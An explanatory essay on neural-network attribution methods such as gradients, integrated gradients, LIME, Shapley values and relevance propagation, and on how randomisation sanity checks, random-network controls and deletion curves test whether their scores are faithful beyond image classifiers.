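# Do attribution methods validated on images stay trustworthy on time series, policies, text and agent logs?

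## What attribution methods compute, and what it means to trust one

An attribution method scores each part of a model's input for its contribution to one chosen output. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the readings of a sensor. For a photograph, the scores form a second picture of the same size, called a heatmap or saliency map, which people usually lay over the original. Researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers, networks that give a picture a score for each label in a fixed set, and tried them on those networks first. People now apply them to time series, policies trained by reinforcement learning (programs that choose actions to earn reward), language models and the logs of agents that call tools.

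People want attribution scores because a model can be right for bad reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. Attribution scores for one post showed that the prediction rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. An engineer who saw this would clean the data and retrain, which is a good decision only if the scores describe the model correctly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of the method Ribeiro and colleagues used, warns that this "is not obvious".

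### Target and baseline

A network usually has many outputs, so the user has to choose which output quantity the attribution scores will explain. This quantity, called the target, could be the class score for "dog", the value a policy assigns to turning left, or the log-probability a language model gives to a word. We write the target as f(x), a single number computed from an input x with parts x₁ to xₙ. The choice of target matters even for photographs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generated images typical of a class by maximising the raw class score instead of the probability, because the probability of one class can rise just because the scores of the others fall. A user who wants to compare classes can use a contrastive target, which is the difference between the observed output and a named alternative, such as the score for "dog" minus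 the score for "cat".

A part's contribution is also measured by comparing the actual input with one where that part is absent. Most networks can't take an input with a part missing, since every pixel must hold some value. The baseline x′ is the reference value that stands for absence, such as a black pixel, a zero reading or a mask token. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of scores a₁ to aₙ for the prediction at x *relative to* x′.

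Fixing the target and the baseline still does not determine the scores. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are n unknown scores and only one prediction to divide among them, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Each method adds its own requirements to narrow these to one.

### Gradient methods

The oldest choice for deep networks is the gradient, the rate at which the target changes as one part of the input changes:

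$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from linear models, in which the weights show which pixels matter. Near any given image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradients, and one backward pass computes them all. For colour images, they took the largest absolute gradient across the three channels, which discards the sign.

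Gradient times input keeps the sign and takes account of how large each part is:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, these products are exactly the terms that add up to the output, apart from any constant. However, they implicitly assume a baseline of zero, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) notes. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives an example: if black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background always gets an attribution of zero, however much the classifier depends on it.

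Both formulas look only at the input's immediate neighbourhood. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, covers the whole distance from the baseline. It starts at x′, moves in a straight line to x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) and using more steps if they do not.

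Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions for a given baseline, but it doesn't determine which baseline to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows why this matters with f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give each input 0.5. Changing only the baseline, to (1, 0), gives all the credit to x₂, because x₁ no longer differs from its baseline value. The axioms behind the method (formal properties that a good attribution should have) also single it out less firmly than its inventors first thought. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves four replacements, each of which holds only within a stated class of methods.

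SmoothGrad addresses a different complaint, that raw gradient maps look like static. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient at a pixel can swing sharply between two images that no person could tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input m times and average the gradients:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

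Noise of 10 to 20% of the value range worked well for them, with little visible gain beyond 50 samples. Some formulas, including Sarpong and Commey's own, average absolute values instead of signed ones. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any blurred model.

### Perturbation methods

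Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the target changes, so they need no access to the inside of the model. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This is called occlusion. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's top label became "tennis ball".

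Leave-one-out is the same idea applied to one part at a time. If x with a struck-out i stands for the input with part i alone set to the baseline or deleted, the score is

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used a relative version of this on text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased single words and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them.

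LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many parts at once, at random, and fits a simple model to the results. For images the parts are super-pixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and a removed patch turns grey. Each altered copy z corresponds to a string z′ of ones and zeros for "present" and "absent". LIME looks for the linear function g of z′ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

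The weight π gives more influence to copies closer to the original, and Ω keeps the number of parts in the explanation small. The coefficients of g are the scores. The copies are sampled at random, so the scores are partly random too. The choice of parts also limits what the method can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no pattern of present and absent patches can explain.

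Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the parts to the baseline one by one, in some order, and crediting each part with the change in the target when it arrives. The Shapley value of a part is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

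Here N is the set of all parts, and x_S is the input with the parts in S at their real values and the rest absent. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods whose explanation is a sum of per-part scores, only Shapley values meet all three of the following requirements. The scores must add up to the output, absent parts must score zero, and a part's score must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before, whatever other parts are present. They also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values with Ω dropped and a particular formula for the weight π.

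The theorem does not define what "absent" means. One can fill in the absent parts from a fixed baseline, from random training examples, or from examples that agree with the parts still present. Sarpong and Commey stress that the last two options coincide only when the parts are statistically independent. An exact calculation evaluates all 2ⁿ subsets of the n parts, so users sample subsets instead. Many of the partly erased inputs are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything in the training data.

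### Relevance propagation

A last family works backwards through the network itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score, divide it among the units of the layer below, divide each of those shares again, and carry on until the shares reach the pixels. The total stays the same at every layer:

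$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_{d} R_d^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(1)}$$

R is the relevance of unit d in layer l, and the relevances in layer 1 are the scores. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that this conservation law is not enough. They give an example of a division that obeys it but gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel could count as evidence against the prediction. Whether the scores are informative therefore depends on the rules for dividing relevance, and those rules depend on the kinds of layer a network contains.

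### One small example

Take a model with two inputs and the output

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

at the point (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). Either input alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network of this kind to show where gradients and perturbations fail.

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, above the cap of 1, so a small change to either input doesn't change the output. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so leave-one-out gives x₁ a score of 0, and by symmetry x₂ as well. SmoothGrad's scores are close to 0 because, with noise of 0.2 on each input, the sum falls below the cap in only about two of every ten thousand draws.

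Integrated gradients follow the line (α, α) from the baseline. The output there is min(1, 2α), so both gradients are 1 until α reaches one half and 0 afterwards, and each integral is 0.5. Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which x₁ and x₂ can be added. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each again gets 0.5.

| Method | What the score measures | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
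|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | effect of a tiny change at (1, 1), in the second case scaled by the input | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.2 | average effect of a tiny change near (1, 1) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Leave-one-out | fall in output when this input alone goes to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | share of the rise from 0 to 1 along the straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | average share of that rise over both orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

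LIME's scores can fall anywhere between those of the two groups, depending on its kernel width σ. Fitting LIME to all four combinations of present and absent inputs, with an intercept and no limit on how many inputs it can use, gives each input a score of p/(1 + p), where p = exp(−1/σ²) is the weight on a copy with one input missing. The score approaches 0 as σ narrows and 0.5 as σ widens, even though the model stays the same.

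All of these numbers are correct. For someone who wants to know whether a plant could do without one of two sensors, the leave-one-out score of 0 is the right answer. The same score would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model used the sensors at all, because two zeros suggest that neither mattered, yet removing both inputs takes the output from 1 to 0. Redundant evidence is common in real data. For example, a film review may call the film both superb and wonderful. Li and colleagues found a related case in a standard set of word vectors, where one of the 50 dimensions dominated almost every task they tried. When they removed it and retrained, another dimension became dominant, and when they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop.

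Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. For min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares single-feature occlusion with several gradient-based methods and reports that all of them are equivalent when the model behaves linearly on the task. Deep networks seldom behave linearly. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

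### Faithfulness and plausibility

Trusting a score therefore cannot mean believing it is the only correct one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes a useful distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model used. Plausibility is how well they match what a person would expect the model to use, and so how convincing they look.

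An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a text model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the model's answer when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would contain no information about how the model reached any answer. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads a model's prediction about a defendant and takes the explanation as the model's reasoning. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

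So people can't test whether a heatmap is faithful by judging whether it looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out scoring explanations against human-made labels, because a method must be able to explain wrong predictions too. Sundararajan and colleagues make a similar point. When the scores fall outside the object, the method may have failed, or the model may really be using the surroundings, as seems to happen with a butterfly photographed on a leaf. This ambiguity limits what some early successes prove. Simonyan and colleagues turned their gradient maps into object outlines and entered them in a localisation contest, where they reached 46.4% error without training on object locations (the winner, which did have such training,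 reached 29.9%). The result is good evidence that the maps tend to fall on the object, but weaker evidence that they show what the network used.

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness: that two models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when its outputs are similar, and that the parts of an input contribute independently. They do not claim that any of these is true, and the two-input example violates the third. Since any explanation simplifies the model, someone can always find an input on which it fails. They therefore propose judging how faithful a method is on a particular task and for particular inputs. Judged this way, a method has no single degree of faithfulness that holds for both photographs and agent logs.

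### What an image classifier supplies

Image classifiers are a forgiving place to compute such scores, for at least five reasons that other settings may not share.

- The input is one fixed object. A photograph is complete before the network runs, and hiding a corner of it does not alter the rest. In an agent's log the later entries are consequences of the earlier ones, so deleting an early message leaves behind a record that could never have occurred.
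- There is one output to explain. The classifier returns a score per label and the user picks a label. A generated paragraph is a long series of outputs, each of which becomes input to the next.
- The parts are many, small and interchangeable. Zeiler and Fergus's network took images of 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 in all, on a common scale. A few wrong scores leave the heatmap looking the same. A log may have a dozen components, among them an instruction and a tool result, and one wrong score can change the whole story.
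- A tolerable "blank" exists. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that a black image is a valid input and also what people think of as no signal, whereas the all-zero vector they use for text is no valid input at all. Even for images the blank is imperfect: *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, notes that grey patches can create visual artefacts and describes filling the hole with generated content instead. In a sensor trace, zero may be a perfectly ordinary measurement.
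- A person can inspect the result. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they looked at maps for 200 random images and judged whether the highlights sat on the object. This checks only plausibility, but it does catch gross errors. Few people could say where the highlights ought to fall on a multichannel sensor recording.

Researchers have since devised tests of attribution methods that don't rely on people judging the scores by eye. A randomisation test replaces the learned weights or the training labels with random ones and checks that the scores change. A removal test deletes the highest-scored parts of the input and checks that this changes the output more than deleting other parts does. Other researchers plant a feature in the data so that they know the right answer in advance. Much of the evidence from these tests comes from photographs. If a test works because pixels can be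 replaced with a harmless blank, or because no single pixel matters much, then passing it on photographs is little evidence that a method can be trusted on a heart trace or an agent's log. We therefore need to know which of these tests remain informative without the conditions above.

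## Checking that the explanation depends on the trained model

The randomisation test compares the heatmaps a method produces for a trained network and for one with random weights. The tester removes nothing from the input, so they don't need a neutral value to replace it, and they don't need to know the correct explanation in advance. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based the test, described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, on the fact that everything a network has learned is in its weights. If the two heatmaps are nearly the same, they cannot help anyone debug the trained network or find out what it learned.

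### The procedure

The tester computes a heatmap for a trained network, replaces some or all of the weights with random numbers, and computes the heatmap again for the same picture. In cascading randomisation, the tester randomises the output layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on until no learned weights remain. In layer-by-layer randomisation, the tester randomises one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in all the others, to show which layers the heatmap depends on.

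A companion test randomises the data. The tester shuffles the training labels and trains a new network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled examples right. The network can only do this by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. The tester then compares the new network's heatmaps with those of the network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the heatmaps stay the same, they do not depend on the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

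Both tests need a measure of similarity, and Adebayo and colleagues used four. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which rank the pixels of each map by score and compare the rankings. One uses signed scores and the other uses absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps by their means, variances and covariance. The fourth summarises the edge directions in each block of 16 by 16 pixels as a "histogram of gradients" and correlates the summaries. To calibrate the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with pure noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a value well above zero indicates shared structure.

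### Which methods passed

Adebayo and colleagues' main network was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 steps. They also used two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

The tests covered gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, along with three methods designed for image networks. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. GradCAM weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps to produce a coarse heatmap. Guided GradCAM multiplies this heatmap by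 the guided backpropagation result to get finer detail.

Gradients and GradCAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were random. In one case, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The maps from the trained network and from a network with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

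Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The maps also stayed similar to the originals when measured by SSIM, edge histograms and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Training on shuffled labels also changed the signs in the maps but left the digit visible.

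A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each score is a pixel value x times a gradient, and that randomisation replaces the gradient g with an unrelated g′. If both gradients are symmetric around zero, have the same distribution and are independent of x, then across pixels

$$\operatorname{Cov}(xg,\,xg') = 0, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(|xg|,\,|xg'|) = \big(\mathbb{E}|g|\big)^2 \operatorname{Var}(|x|)$$

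The signed maps are uncorrelated, but the absolute maps are correlated because both follow the brightness of the picture. For a digit with ink of value 1 on a fifth of the pixels and zero elsewhere, and with independent, normally distributed gradients, the Pearson correlation between the two maps is 0 with signs and 0.58 without them.

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that their method passes if the tester keeps the signs of the scores. This is a good defence of the scores, because the sign separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. But people often display the scores as heatmaps that show only strength, and the defence doesn't apply to those.

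### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It involves no trained model at all, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some heatmaps. They explained the resemblance with a very small network that slides one 3 by 3 filter w over the picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

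$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \max\big(0,\,(w*x)_{ij}\big), \qquad \frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\; w_{km}$$

Here a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In a uniformly grey patch, the units are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Where the brightness changes, only some units are active, and the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. This happens with any filter weights, including random ones.

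Edges also tend to lie on the object, which is usually the most detailed thing in a photograph, so a map of edges looks like a plausible explanation of the label "bird". A further reason applies to guided backpropagation, since some rules for passing scores backwards produce results that barely depend on a network's later layers.

### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the images may have caused some of the failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct heatmap for the trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond to the digit, so the two maps can agree even if the method depends on the weights. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld propose repeating the comparison over several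 tasks, including artificial ones where trained and random networks should attend to different things.

In one of their tasks, half the digits are missing their bottom half, and the network is trained to detect whether anything is missing. Another task adds a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. For photographs, they put two images side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depends only on the espresso's group. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy.

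Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. In the image of the espresso and baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso when the network was fine-tuned, and both halves when its weights were random. The evidence is a set of example maps with no similarity scores, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether.

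The original finding still holds, but more narrowly. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method independent of the model shouldn't be used to debug it, and their tasks do not make the two bone X-ray maps any easier to tell apart. On ordinary single-object pictures, a guided backpropagation map still can't reliably show whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a carefully run test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested passed.

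Whether a method passes can depend on the model as well as the task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied one method, a smoothed form of guided backpropagation, to several networks that draw boxes around objects. The method failed the test on one of these detectors when all the weights were random. Each result therefore applies to a method on a particular model and task, much as Jacovi and Goldberg proposed for faithfulness in general.

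### Failing for other reasons

Guided backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test, which makes the network's weights random. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the highest-scored regions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation mattered much more to the network's output than those chosen by gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The paper offers two reasons why the randomisation test might rank these methods wrongly.

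One is noise. The structural similarity of two patches A and B includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. A method can therefore do better on the test by being noisier, which makes it no more faithful.

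The other reason is that a partly random network is still partly trained. Suppose the lower layers keep their weights and compute features φ(x), and the random upper layers g turn these into an output, so that f(x) = g(φ(x)). If φ does not respond to some pixel, f cannot respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful method should therefore give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, a standard image network, and randomised the rest. The grass and the surface of a lake had low relevance both before and after.

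Strong features also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues considered two equally large groups of units feeding into a unit with random, normally distributed weights, where every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other. They proved that if the strong group makes a positive contribution, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of matching it. ResNets preserve even more of the original computation because their skip connections copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should not have changed much.

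These arguments explain why a method may change only moderately during a cascade. They apply less well to a method whose map stays the same when every weight is random, as in the bone X-ray example, because no learned features remain. Binder and colleagues do not reject the principle behind the test, but they recommend using it only to check whether randomisation affects the explanation, not to rank the methods that pass.

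This advice matters because researchers have treated passing as a reason to favor a method. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input so that the outline of a handwritten 3 disappears when the network has learned only random data. It similarly modified relevance propagation so that the outline of a bird disappears. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its maps become less similar as more layers are randomized. Both results rule out a serious defect, but they are not a reason to prefer either method to another that also passes, since pure noise would pass too.

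### Repairs, and the choice of measure

In response, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) built two new versions of the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The "smooth" version adds random noise to the input and averages the heatmaps over 50 noisy copies before comparing the trained and randomised networks. It also randomises from the bottom layer upwards, so that no learned features survive beneath the random layers. As expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, gradient methods did worse once averaging had removed some of their noise, while guided backpropagation barely changed. But the effect on the overall comparison was small. The largest gap in structural similarity between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet.

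The "efficient" version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, takes the share p_b in each bin, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network becomes random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b} p_b \log p_b$$

Here e is the original map and ê is the map for the random network. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to produce a less informative, more disordered map, so a positive q counts in a method's favour. Two noisy maps therefore no longer score well just for being uncorrelated. However, q cannot detect changes in where the scores are, because a histogram does not record their positions. If randomisation moved every score to a different pixel, the map would change completely and q would still be zero.

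Hedström and colleagues also warn about how the original test scaled each map. It used the map's smallest and largest values, which vary almost arbitrarily from one method to another. Dividing each score by the square root of the map's average squared score is more stable.

The choice of similarity measure can reverse the conclusion about whether an explanation depends on the trained model. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) describes a small transformer for medical images that produces a heatmap of 196 patches with each prediction. The paper tests this heatmap alongside several standard methods by comparing maps from before and after all the weights are randomised, using 28 images per method. Cosine similarity treats the two maps as lists of numbers and measures the angle between them. Top-10% overlap is the share of the highest-scored 10% of patches that stay the same, which would be about 0.10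 by chance.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| GradCAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE (averages the effects of random masks) | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Cosine similarity showed almost no change in the model's own map after the trained weights were removed. But the patches the map marked as important overlapped with the original ones no more than expected by chance, which is the result expected from a map that depends on the trained weights. The map's scores are all positive, and if such scores vary only a little around their average, any two maps will have a high cosine similarity. For two unrelated maps whose scores have a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, the cosine is 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96.

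Angelakis warns against relying on cosine alone, but calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method on every measure. The overlap figures do not support that, since integrated gradients kept more of its top patches than any other method in the table. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found a milder disagreement between measures for another image transformer, whose maps looked more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. A tester should choose the measure to suit the use. For example, someone who reads only the top few patches needs to know whether those patches change.

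### Text and other data

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the test on Inception and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used integrated gradients with and without its usual multiplier x − x′, the input minus the baseline.

For photographs, the maps made without the multiplier looked random from the third step of the cascade, while those made with it still showed the object and had almost twice the structural similarity. For text, the scores changed with or without the multiplier, and the median cosine similarity between the scores before and after was close to zero.

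The difference comes from how scores are computed for each kind of data. In a photograph, the multiplier has the shape of the object, so that shape appears in the heatmap. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, and an attribution method scores each number. People cannot interpret these scores separately, so Kokhlikyan and colleagues added them up to get one score per token. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, so little of the input's own structure remains.

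Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attribution scores are more sensitive to random weights for text than for images. But their main comparison uses structural similarity for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used signed rank correlation for both, the medians were near zero, with more spread for text. The apparent difference in sensitivity therefore depends partly on the measure. Their advice to compare the explanation with and without the multiplier applies to both images and text.

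It should matter for sensor data too. Each reading in a time series usually has its own score, as a pixel does, so the multiplier can carry the peaks of the trace into the explanation whatever the model has learned. A doctor might find high scores on a heart trace convincing just because they fall on its peaks. Researchers have also randomised agents that play Atari games, whose inputs are pictures, so people could make the same mistake with them.

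### Random networks as controls

A program that ignored the model and drew new random scores each time would pass the randomisation test. A tester therefore also needs to measure the quality of the scores and compare it with the quality measured when the same method is applied to a network with nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that all interpretability research should use such controls. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Regions of its brain seemed to respond to human emotions because the standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of regions tested.

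The proposed control is a significance test. The researcher chooses a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits. For attribution, T could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of changing the inputs. The researcher computes it for the trained network and then for B networks of the same design with random weights:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\,\}}{B + 1}$$

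With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Random scores give a method no advantage in this test, because they would predict the effects of changes equally badly for every network. A method can pass even when two maps share edges, provided that its scores fit the trained network better than the random ones.

The published results come from probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information was already in the words,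 and the random layers preserved it.

A third experiment shows that the choice of control matters. It used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the random copies kept the learned word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the input) and had random weights only in the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. This control isolates what the layers above the embeddings add, whereas randomising everything would also have removed what the model had learned about individual words. Tests of attribution on text involve the same choice between randomising the whole model and keeping the learned embeddings.

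These experiments show how easily a probe can seem to succeed, but they do not measure how often attribution scores would fail the same control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls beating a random network a weak test, because several incompatible explanations may pass it. Redundancy is one cause, as in the earlier two-input example. If a network copies its input to A and B, and either copy is enough for an output of 1, an explanation that names only A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that names only B. But if someone sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, while the explanation that names only B predicts 0.

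## Checking by removal and by planted evidence

Removal tests check whether an attribution method ranks the parts of an input well. A method may rank them badly even when its scores beat those from a random network.

### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, the tester sorts the parts by score, replaces the highest-scored part with the baseline and records the target. The tester then does the same with the next part and carries on until nothing of the input is left. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with a completely blank input and restores the parts, again beginning with the highest score. The usual summary is the area under the curve. With n equal steps and recorded outputs p₀ to pₙ, it is

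$$A = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{p_0}{2} + p_1 + \dots + p_{n-1} + \frac{p_n}{2}\right)$$

A good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has four patches, and a method ranks them in the order face, body, grass, sky. The table shows invented probabilities for the label "dog".

| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
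| Deletion, face first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Insertion, face first | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 |

With the opposite ranking, the same model gives 0.675 for deletion and 0.325 for insertion, so the ranking that starts with the face does better on both curves. On real photographs, testers remove pixels in batches and average the results over many pictures, and they often record accuracy instead of a probability.

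Inserting patches from highest score to lowest produces the same pictures, in reverse order, as deleting them from lowest to highest. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes both the insertion and deletion tests as deletion, either "most relevant first" or "least relevant first".

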